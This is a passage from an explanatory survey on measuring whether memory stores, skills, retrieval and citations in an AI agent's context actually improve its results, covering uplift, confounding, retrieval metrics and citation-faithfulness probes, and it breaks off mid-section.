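# Measuring whether a component of an agent's context improves its behaviour

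## What does it mean for part of an agent's context to help?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it reads text, called its context, and chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. It reads the result before taking the next step. The software around the model, called its scaffold, assembles the context and carries out the actions. A run is one attempt at one task, from first prompt to final result.

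The user's request and the record of the work so far are unavoidable parts of an agent's context. Developers add the rest because they think it will help. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes the text that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction file for the project enters the context at the start of every session. A rule tied to certain files enters when the agent reads one of them. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, and the agent sees only a short description unless it opens the rest. Agents may also use documents retrieved by a search, or a memory store of notes from earlier work. Each such separable part is a context component.

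Suppose a company gives a memory store to a coding agent that fixes bugs in its billing software. After each task, the scaffold saves a few notes, for instance that the refund tests fail without a local database. Before the next task, it searches the notes using the text of the new bug report and puts the best matches into the context. Mem0, a memory system for agents, worked roughly like this in the experiments in *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026). The store helps if the agent does better with it than it would have done without it.

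### Two outcomes for every task

Statisticians write such questions in terms of potential outcomes. For a given bug, let Y(1) be the result if the agent has the memory store and Y(0) the result if it does not, with 1 for a run that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. The effect on that bug is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if memory turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Uplift is the average of this quantity, for the same agent and the same tasks:

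uplift = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over tasks and repeated runs. With pass-or-fail results, uplift is the pass rate with the component minus the pass rate without it. *UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a set of memories this way, comparing the agent that has them with the same agent on the same task with no memory.

A single run can't show whether the memory helped, because the run either has the memory or lacks it. If the agent fixes the refund bug with the memory, the log records Y(1) = 1 but not Y(0), and the agent might have fixed the bug without the memory.

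A doctor can't go back and see how the same patient would have done without the treatment, but the company can restore the old code and run the agent on the same bug again without memory. However, the model samples its output, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens with a small open model, Gemma 4 31B. Of 48 coding tasks that the agent tried twice, without memory both times, 9 changed outcome. Renor also compared the agent with and without an automatic reminder of its own last finding. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without. On 50 further tasks, it solved 18 with and 23 without, bringing the totals to 47 and 48. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from one pair of runs on one bug, and even a few dozen pairs can lead it to the wrong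 conclusion.

The average uplift is easier to measure. The scaffold can flip a coin before each run and include the memory only on heads. The coin flip doesn't depend on how hard the bug is, so each group of runs is a fair sample of how the agent would do on all the tasks with or without the memory. Over many repeated experiments, the difference between the two observed pass rates would therefore average out to the average uplift. A single experiment can still put more of the hard bugs in one group by chance, but the resulting error tends to shrink as the number of runs grows.

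The probability that a component enters a given run is its propensity. If a fair coin decides, the propensity is 0.5 for every task. Other values are allowed, and they may differ between kinds of task, but each must lie strictly between zero and one, a requirement called positivity. If the memory always enters on database bugs, the logs contain no run on a database bug without it, and collecting more logs under the same rule will not add one.

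When positivity fails, an estimated effect of zero can be mistaken for a real finding. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) consider deleting a memory from the store and checking for a change. If the search never retrieves that memory, the model reads the same text either way, so the estimated effect is zero, just as it would be for a useless memory. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, they found that the search never retrieved 54% of the memories an answer required. A team that deleted memories with zero measured effect would have thrown these out.

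### How a helpful memory can look harmful

Most teams have logs rather than randomized experiments, so the obvious approach is to compare the runs that had memory with the runs that did not.

Take 200 bugs, 100 easy and 100 hard. Without memory the agent passes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. With memory it passes 90% and 30%. So the uplift is 10 points on both. But the scaffold does not include memory at random. It attaches memory to 20 of the easy bugs and 80 of the hard ones, perhaps because long, tangled bug reports match more of the stored notes. The log then looks like this:

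| Bugs | With memory: passed | Without memory: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The pass rate with memory is 10 points higher in each of the first two rows but 26 points lower in the last, because most of the bugs that got memory were hard. Without memory, the agent would have passed 16 of the 20 easy ones and 16 of the 80 hard ones, or 32% overall. The other 100 bugs had a pass rate of 68%, so the group that got memory would have been 36 points behind without it. Memory added 10 points, which left that group 26 points behind.

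This distortion is confounding. It arises because something, here the difficulty of the bug, affects both whether the component is present and how well the run goes. In general:

observed gap = effect on the tasks that got the component + gap the groups would have shown anyway

Randomising removes the second term on average. With a fair coin, each side would get about 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, and the pass rates would be 60% with memory and 50% without. An analyst could also recover the 10 points from the log in the table by reweighting the runs, but only if they knew that difficulty influenced which runs got memory. Reweighting is possible here because the propensities are 0.2 for easy bugs and 0.8 for hard ones, so positivity holds.

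The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real data. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) reproduces a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than the less invasive procedure on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). But it succeeded less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%) because surgeons used it mostly on large stones.

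Agent memory is open to the same error. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes scoring each memory by the success rate of the runs that retrieved it, and says that this measures association, not cause. When Simsek built task difficulty into a simulation, the scores correlated negatively with the memories' true usefulness, at about −0.33. Within the hard tasks alone, the correlation was weakly positive, at about 0.14. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports a case with real runs, on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. An agent with a memory of its own past failures had got stuck in 16 simulated household tasks. The experimenters wiped the memory and ran all 16 again. The agent still did not solve 14 of them within ten trials, so those tasks were hard with or without the memory. It solved the other 2 on the first trial, whereas with the memory it had needed seven and eight.

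### Available, delivered, acted on

"The agent has memory" can mean that the agent could consult a memory store, that text from the store reaches the model, that this text changes what the agent does, or that the task goes better as a result. People often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for the next, but each can easily be true without the next.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave a coding agent a store with four notes relevant to its task, working tools to read them, and instructions to do so. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. Notes did reach the agent when the scaffold inserted them into its context. But all 12 graded runs in the study passed their tests, even those without memory, so delivering notes could not raise the success rate on that task. Giampieri saw a similar failure to use skills. In 198 attempts where the context listed a new skill's description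 on every turn, the agent never opened the skill. It opened the skill in 28 of 66 attempts where the description appeared only after the agent touched matching files.

Sometimes a software bug keeps the agent from using the component. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, discovered that their system had been saving its reasoning to a store that nothing read. In every earlier comparison of "memory on" with "memory off", neither condition had used memory. After they fixed the bug, the search could find something to recall for only 24% of the questions.

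Behnam and Wang show algebraically that, for a given question, the effect of having a memory in the store is the probability that the search retrieves it times its effect once retrieved. If notes add 10 points when retrieved, and the search retrieves them in a quarter of runs, then switching the store on adds 2.5 points on average. The company needs the 2.5-point uplift to decide whether to run the store, and the 10-point uplift to decide whether its notes are any good.

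An agent may not use the text it is given. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations. They used a language model as a judge to trace each delivered note through the rest of the run. Most notes were irrelevant to the task, and the agent made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. Pass rates with memory stayed within 0.4 points of the same agent's pass rate without it.

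Evidence that an agent acted on a note does not show that the note improved the outcome either. In Xu and colleagues' data, 89 of the 383 runs in which the judge found a note helpful failed, and 5 of the 16 in which it found a note harmful passed. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs with and without a skill on 49 tasks and counts 696 differences in behaviour, but the pass rate rose by an average of 0.34 points and did not change on 45 of the tasks. With only one run per condition, some of those differences must be the ordinary variation that Renor measured. The agent also already passed many of the tasks without the skill, so a change in behaviour could hardly raise the pass rate on them.

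### Compared with what?

Y(0) needs as careful a description as Y(1). "Without the component" could mean with nothing in its place, with other text of the same length, or with the next best component, and this choice can determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skills for web development. For the model Qwen3 Coder, adding a matching skill lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 2.3 points, while adding an irrelevant skill of equal length lowered it by 3.5. The matching skill was therefore worse than no skill but 1.2 points better than an irrelevant one, because its content offset only part of the harm done by the extra length. For GPT-5.1, the extra length lowered the share by 0.2 points, and the matching content lowered it by a further 1.1. Developers need the comparison with no skill to decide whether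 to install a skill, and the comparison with an irrelevant one to decide whether to rewrite it or just shorten it.

Filler can sometimes help. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) studied a skill, inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, that tells a model to attack its own code. With eight attempts at each problem, a very small model solved 34.8% of the problems without the skill and 56.7% with it. A placebo of the same length, containing ordinary good advice about programming, came within 2.4 points of the full skill, a difference well within chance. Most of the 22-point gain therefore seems to come from having some structured advice in the prompt.

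Comparing a component with a rival is a harder test than comparing it with nothing. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) reports that the memory system Mem0 correctly answered 72.7% of 88 questions about past conversations. Plain search over the same conversations scored 61.4% with a weak embedding model (the part that turns text into numbers so that a computer can match it by meaning) and 73.9% with a stronger one. Mem0 therefore wins by about 11 points or loses by 1.2, depending on a part of the baseline that few readers would check. Mem0 also needed over 1,000 model calls to build each store, while plain search needed none. Comparing Mem0 only with no memory would have hidden these differences. On the full benchmark of 500 questions, the model scored 2.2% with no history and 3.2% with random pieces of it, so almost any working memory would look good. The company with the billing software should compare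 its store with whatever it would otherwise use, which might well be a search over old bug reports.

### Which outcome?

So far Y has been a pass or a fail, but it can be any result the company cares about. Memory may change one result without changing another. Xu and colleagues found practically no effect on success, but cost per run rose by between 9% and 293% across the four configurations. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) treats success, cost, number of rounds and elapsed time as separate outcomes.

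Liang and colleagues instead combine success and cost in one score. With R for task performance between 0 and 1, and C for cost up to some cap, a run that performs well enough scores

R × [1 + γ(1 − C/cap)]

and any other run scores just R. The number γ sets how much economy is worth. At γ = 0.2, a perfect run at half the cap scores 1.1 and a perfect run at the full cap scores 1.0, so a memory that only saves money has positive uplift. The choice of γ is a judgement about value, and no experiment will supply it.

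Evaluations should count harm separately, because an average can hide it. If, out of 100 bugs, memory helps an agent fix 10 it would have missed but makes it fail on 8 it would have fixed, the average shows only a gain of 2 percentage points. Even relevant memory can do harm. Liang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent asked for a waterproof backpack under $60. Without memory it buys one for $49, but with memory it follows an earlier recommendation and buys one for $89. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports that memory also made coding agents fail tasks they could otherwise solve, mainly because they reused old experience without checking that it still applied.

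Counting the tasks that a component harms or rescues requires repeated runs. In Renor's 98 pairs, the agent solved 7 tasks only without the reminder and 6 only with it. But about one task in five switches between success and failure across identical runs, so these results don't show that the reminder harmed those 7 tasks or rescued those 6.

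## What does a retrieval hit rate say about task success?

Running the agent repeatedly is expensive, but a team can score its search without running the agent. The team needs only a set of queries and a list of the stored items relevant to each. These scores are proxy metrics, which the team measures in place of the outcome it cares about, here the pass rate.

### Scoring a search

The hit rate at k is the share of queries for which at least one relevant item appears in the top k results. Recall at k is the share of all the relevant items that appear there. Precision at k is the share of the k results that are relevant. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, also takes account of order and of degrees of relevance. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, give a standard formula, in which relᵢ is the relevance grade of the item at rank i:

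DCG@k = sum over ranks 1 to k of (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible ordering

Suppose the billing company's store holds three notes relevant to the refund bug. One explains the missing database and has grade 2, and the other two have grade 1. The search returns five notes, with the grade-2 note in second place and one grade-1 note in fourth. This counts as a hit, with recall of 2/3 and precision of 2/5. DCG is 3/log₂3 + 1/log₂5 = 2.32. The best ordering would score 3 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 4.13, so nDCG is 0.56. Swapping the first two notes raises nDCG to 0.83 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The agent gets the same five notes either way, and none of these scores measure what it does with them.

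### From a hit to a passed test

A retrieved note can turn a failure into a pass only if it actually applies to the bug, it contains information the agent lacks, the agent reads and follows it, and the result depends on that information. A hit rate measures at most the first of these conditions.

A hit rate also depends on what counts as "relevant". *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) examined memories that shared people or topics with a question but came from the wrong occasion. SimpleMem, an earlier memory system, ranked such a memory first for 44% to 54% of the questions analysed, depending on the model. If the labels only record whether a memory is on topic, these count as hits. A benchmark can also reveal which facts are irrelevant. In an early version of the test in *What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026), the irrelevant facts carried a literal marker. Restoring the marker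 raised the recall of a word-matching search by 9 to 10 points on queries that did not name any fact to look for.

The agent may not need the retrieved information to complete the task. *MemAudit* (2026) reports that agents with no memory completed nearly all of its tasks. In Xu and colleagues' coding runs, 68% of the cases where the judge found a note helpful were on tasks the agent had solved in all four of its runs without memory.

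Agents often ignore notes they receive (see the previous section), but how the scaffold presents a note matters too, and poor presentation can make answers worse without changing the hit rate. Yang, Kan and colleagues isolated this effect with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system. Their system, RaMem, normally gives the model each retrieved memory along with details such as its date, session and participants. They removed these details from what the model read and left the search unchanged. On questions tied to a particular time, the right memory still reached the top ten for 80.7% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 72.2% with Qwen3-8B, exactly as before. But the answers' F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.596 to 0.563 with GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.523 to 0.425 with Qwen3-8B.

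Finally, the agent may receive information it lacked and still fail for another reason. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) bypassed the search and gave coding agents the summaries that its labels marked as relevant to each task. GPT-5.3 Codex resolved 23.9% of tasks, up from 22.6%. This is roughly the most a better search over those summaries could have achieved for that agent.

### How closely relevance tracks answer quality

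Most direct comparisons come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and a model writes an answer from them. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, define the utility of a set of documents as

utility = (answer quality with them − answer quality without) / answer quality without

which is uplift as a fraction of the baseline. They gave a small model, Llama-3-8B, up to 15 passages for each of 97 search queries. They scored each answer by its similarity to passages that human assessors had judged relevant.

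With five passages, Tian and colleagues found a small positive correlation between nDCG and utility across queries. The correlation weakened as they added passages, although average utility kept rising. Some queries with highly relevant passages gained little, but they found no evidence of large gains from poor passages. In this test, relevance looks closer to necessary than sufficient. If anything, the scoring should have favoured relevance, since an answer that borrows the wording of a relevant passage scores well.

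Retrieval quality seemed more closely related to answer quality when results were averaged over many queries. On a further 6,980 queries, five passages from BM25, a keyword-matching method, improved answers by 6.2% over no passages, while five from a stronger neural ranker improved them by 9.4%. On the original queries, passages that assessors had judged irrelevant changed answer quality by between −3.6% and +1.4%.

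Song and colleagues found a sharper mismatch. They took BM25's top five passages for each of 2,724 questions and varied only how the system reordered or dropped them before a 7-billion-parameter model answered. Their method, Information Gain Pruning, measures how much each passage reduces the model's uncertainty about its next words and drops the passages that reduce it too little.

| Method | nDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | nDCG, up to five | F1, up to five |
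|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Best relevance reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Strict pruning | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Strict pruning has the lowest nDCG but produces the best answers. This is weaker evidence against nDCG than it seems, because the mismatch appears when a system drops passages. When the model reads one passage, the five methods that only reorder passages rank nearly the same on nDCG and F1. When it reads five, those methods all give it the same text in a different order, and their F1 scores differ by only 0.003. If none of the passages for a question is relevant, nDCG is zero whether the model reads all five or none, so leaving them out doesn't raise the score. The relevance labels are also sparse, marking BM25's first passage as relevant for only about one question in twenty.

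The prompt lengths suggest that leaving passages out mattered a great deal. On the full set of 3,610 questions, BM25 prompts averaged 216 tokens (the word fragments that models read) with one passage and 835 with five, so a passage takes about 155 tokens and the rest of the prompt about 61. With strict pruning and at most one passage, prompts averaged 104 tokens. Fewer than three questions in ten can therefore have come with a passage, and the model apparently answered the others with no retrieved text. Song and colleagues do not report results with retrieval switched off, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing good passages rather than from not retrieving.

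Recall can also mean the share of the true closest matches that a fast, approximate search finds. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that lowering this recall to 0.4 barely changed answer quality on three sets of questions. Presumably the next-closest passages were almost as useful.

A count of retrieved items is a weaker proxy for task success than any of these. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) ran three memory systems on 40 shopping tasks, each with six dependent steps. Mem0 retrieved 11.4 records per run and raised the share of steps completed by 7.9 points over no memory. Acontext retrieved more records, 14.7 per run, but raised the share by only 2.3 points. Its count included two built-in records returned at the first step, before it had stored anything about the task. The gain also depended on the model. Mem0 added 16.5 points with GPT-5.5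 and nothing with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Where retrieval scores predict well

The best evidence in favour of retrieval metrics comes from *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026), which combined 15 retrieval systems with several pipelines that write reports or long answers. For each request, human assessors had listed the separate facts that a good answer should contain. The outcome was the share of these facts that the answer stated with a citation to a document containing them. The predictor was a version of nDCG that rewards documents for the listed facts they contain, with less credit for facts that a higher-ranked document already covers.

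On complex report requests, the correlation between the retrieval score and the outcome across the 15 systems was 0.81 for a pipeline that searched once and then wrote, 0.46 to 0.49 for pipelines in which the model wrote extra queries, and 0.29 for one that kept searching to fill gaps. An agent that runs its own searches most resembles the last pipeline, where the correlation was weakest.

The metric also mattered. For individual report requests, the coverage score's correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, while the correlation for ordinary nDCG, which is based on whether each document is relevant, ranged from −0.02 to 0.14. Five documents that repeat one fact may all be relevant, but a report needs the other facts too. On short questions, which a single good document can often answer, ordinary nDCG did nearly as well as the coverage score.

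These results support using retrieval scores to choose between retrievers when both stages aim at the same facts. They don't show that the model needed retrieval, because Samuel and colleagues did not test it without retrieval. Their main outcome measure would not have allowed a fair test, since it required citations, and a model with no documents to cite would score zero however much it knew. With a second evaluator that did not require citations, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.68. On articles about major news events, which the model had probably learned about in training, better retrieval correlated with lower coverage of the facts (−0.58) but greater accuracy (0.65).

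Memory systems show a similar pattern. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) found that hit rate at 10 and recall both rose with answer quality on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Hit rate at 1 was a less reliable guide to answer quality. MemPalace ranked a relevant item first much more often than HippoRAG, but HippoRAG had more hits in the top ten and gave slightly better answers.

Huang built a case in which recall predicts task success almost perfectly. A small model answered questions about invented facts, and without memory it got none right. Whenever the required fact reached the model, it answered 71% to 75% of questions correctly, whatever else was in the context. Accuracy was therefore about three quarters of recall. A search that delivered the fact for 47% of questions led to 36% correct answers, and one that delivered it for 31% led to 23%. In this case the model can't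 succeed without the fact, one fact is enough, and its value doesn't depend on which search found it, conditions that few coding tasks meet.

The searches being compared must also draw on the same store. In Huang's test, a query-matching search over the whole history had 69 points higher recall than a search that returned the latest items from a five-item buffer. When both searches used the buffer, the difference was 15.5 points.

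### Why the better retriever can still be worse than none

Let h be the hit rate, a the average uplift on tasks with a hit, and b the average uplift on tasks without one. Then

uplift = h × a + (1 − h) × b = b + h × (a − b)

After a miss, the agent still reads whatever the search returned, so b can be negative. If two retrievers have the same a and b, and a is larger than b, the one with the higher hit rate has the higher uplift. But a retriever is better than no retrieval only if its uplift is above zero, and you can't determine that from the hit rate alone.

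Suppose a hit raises the pass rate by 2 points and a miss lowers it by 6. Retrieval then helps only if the hit rate is above 75%. A retriever with a hit rate of 60% would lower the pass rate by 1.2 points, and one with a hit rate of 70% would lower it by 0.4, so the company should use neither, even though the second is better.

The values of a and b vary widely between tasks. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, had a model pick out memories that contained what a question asked for. Adding such a memory to the context raised accuracy from 15.6% to 50.0%, while adding a control memory lowered it from 14.3% to 11.9%. These figures come from only 32 and 42 pairs of memory and question, respectively, but they imply that retrieval would raise accuracy overall at any hit rate above about 7%. On their software and scientific coding tasks, memories had no measurable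 effect, so a higher hit rate would have made no measurable difference.

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) included the missing baseline. They gave a coding agent suggested files from three retrievers, including their own, on 500 real software issues. They scored the retrievers separately, on other issues.

| Retriever | Precision | Recall | Issues resolved | Tokens per resolved issue |
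|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 0.386 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 0.468 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 0.677 | 0.435 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

Ranking the three retrievers by precision gives the same order as ranking them by the share of issues resolved, while ranking them by recall puts Jina ahead of CodeGrep. But only a comparison with the agent without retrieval shows that BM25 made the agent more expensive without helping it resolve more issues. CodeGrep's gain of 1.2 points is six issues, and published results for the same agent without retrieval vary by about 0.7 points, so the ranking by issues resolved could be partly due to chance. The saving in tokens is much larger.

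Recall can be a better guide to task success than precision. *ContextBench* (2026) ran five coding agents on GPT-5 and compared the code they inspected with the code that experts had marked as necessary. The agent that solved the most tasks (51.2%) had the lowest precision in the files it opened (0.336), while the agent with the highest precision (0.709) solved 47.2%. Recall followed success more closely, but this is weak evidence because there were only five agents and they differed in many other ways.

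One plausible explanation is that the scores measure different stages of the agent's run. Chen and colleagues scored a list of files that the agent received at the start. The agent could find a file missing from the list, but a wrong file took up space in its context. *ContextBench* scored everything the agent opened during the run, and an agent that never opens a necessary file will struggle to make the right change. A team therefore has to check a retrieval metric against its own agent's results before using it to choose a retriever.

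## Does a citation or visible use show that material changed the result?

Teams often check whether an answer cites a document, or whether the log shows the agent doing what a note advised. Neither shows that the material changed the result, because a model can cite a document it didn't need, and an agent can do what a note advises for some other reason. This evidence is still closer to the outcome than retrieval scores such as hit rate, which describe only the text that reaches the model.

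### Supporting a claim and producing it

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Comparing the answer with the document can't show whether this happened, because the output would be the same if the model had relied on the document.

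A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to check a fact, such as the capital of a country. It doesn't show a team whether its document collection improves answers, because the model might have named the right capital without the collection.

Citing the right documents also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model 7,405 questions that each required facts from two documents. Its citations matched the required documents fairly well, with an average F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72, but it answered only 54% of the questions correctly.

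### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues devised a test, later named the planting probe, for post-rationalisation. Command R+, a model trained to give answers with citations, answered a question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no evidence to that passage, so a faithful citation should still point to the original source.

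Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a retrieved document that the original answer had not cited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage that the sentence had not cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although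 the article on Ledger was still in its context.

This happened for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original probe lacked. They asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

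effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

In their main test, the second rate must be zero, so the 14.0% is unchanged. This is because they chose only passages that the answer had not cited for that claim, and removing the four words restores the original prompt.

The control matters much more in another version, where they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They had selected these passages for being cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the passage somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10.4 to 21.1 points, although the 79% to 90% alone would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting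 raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations in this stricter way, so citations for other sentences need not explain their 55%.

The 14.0% measures how the model chooses its citations and doesn't show where it gets its answers. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and attached the wrong number, or it may have already known the cast. The other 86% of citations aren't necessarily faithful either, since a model answering from memory could keep citing whichever passage matches best. Khan and Bhuyan also offer a more innocent explanation, which is that their prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words after planting. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

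In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which ones switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda, which may explain why a few words can be enough to prompt a citation. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can choose a citation in parallel with producing the answer.

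Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations followed the planted words for 12.8% to 14.7% of claims, close to the original model's rate. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, and the agents were given fixed passages instead of searching.

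### Relying on a passage without needing it

A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the fact in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967", so it had followed the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037, which it must have remembered, and cited two of the altered passages.

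Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this test. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages, so citations barely helped to tell the two apart.

The exact rates depend on the edit. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test partly measures a sensible refusal to repeat an implausible date. An early version of the test also left the true value in the passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

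Automatic citation checkers, which judge whether a passage implies a claim, did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't fully explain their result, because the edited passages contradicted these claims and an accurate checker should have detected the contradiction. Their argument still holds for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker will approve a citation if the unedited passage agrees with the model's memory.

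Their data also show that relying on a passage is different from benefiting from it. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions with no passages at all and recorded whether it could produce the original value. Combining this with the editing test gives four groups of claims:

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
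| Could not | 199 | 6 |

For the 191 claims in the top left, changing the passages changed the answer, so the passages determined what the model wrote and a citation to them could be entirely faithful. Yet the model could give the same value with no passages, so the passages' uplift was about zero. Even a faithful citation doesn't show what the model would have answered without the passages.

### Following a memory through a run

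Coding agents seldom cite their notes, so evidence of use has to come from their actions. Xu and colleagues looked for this evidence in 8,000 recorded coding runs, using a method called MemUse. For every memory entry that reached the agent, a judging model decides whether the entry applied to the task, whether evidence in the run confirmed or contradicted it, and whether it contained anything new to the agent. The model then looks for later actions that used a detail only the entry had supplied. If it finds any, it traces their consequences to the end of the run and rates the effect as helpful, harmful, neutral or undetermined.

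Software rejects a judge's rating if the judge has not opened the records the rating depends on. For example, to conclude that an entry had no influence, the judge must read every step where the entry could have caused an action.

In an example from the judge's instructions, the verdict on a memory depends on what the agent did before receiving it. At step 6 an agent receives a memory advising a delay between retries of a network request, and at step 7 it adds the delay. The judge gives the memory no credit if the agent had already planned the delay at step 4. If the agent had only asked whether a delay was needed, the judge treats the memory's influence as undetermined. If the agent had only printed the code, the judge counts the memory as acted on.

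The judge credits the memory in that last case, even though a capable agent might have thought of the delay on its own. Only runs without the memory could show how often an agent would have done so. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their verdicts as observations about a recorded run, "not a counterfactual effect on task success".

Agents acted on only 714 of the 172,194 memory entries that the judge rated. The judge rated most of these (421) as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. Yet memory barely changed the pass rates, and the small number of entries that agents acted on helps to explain why.

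Of the runs in which the judge found a helpful memory, 294 passed. But 258 of those were on tasks the agent reliably solved without memory, so few of them would have failed without it. That leaves 36 passes out of 8,000 runs. Even if the agent would have failed all 36 without memory, memory would have raised the pass rate by less than half a percentage point.

This estimate covers only influence that the judge could detect, and Xu and colleagues stress that a rating of no influence does not mean there was none. They gave the judge the reference solution to each task and did not measure how often its ratings agreed with those of human reviewers.

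Memory might seem to have influenced some results without the agent visibly using it. In 71 runs, the agent passed with memory on a task it had failed four times without it. The judge found no memory that the agent had acted on in 64 of these runs. In another 87 runs, the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved four times without it, and the judge found no action based on memory in 80 of them.

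But Xu and colleagues also compared the runs without memory with each other. Of the 500 tasks, each run in a pair solved on average about 18 that the other did not. Compared with a run without memory, a run with memory gained 17 to 20 tasks and lost 15 to 21, depending on the configuration. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore enough to explain changes of this size.

### What would two runs without the skill look like?

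*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* lacks this last comparison, although its main conclusion depends on it. The method compares a run with a skill to a run without it. It divides each run into stages, such as exploring the code and fixing errors, and matches steps between the runs by the wording of the agent's reasoning. It records a divergence when matched steps touch different files, write different content or get different results, or when an action appears in only one run. Rules then label the divergences that fit one of five patterns.

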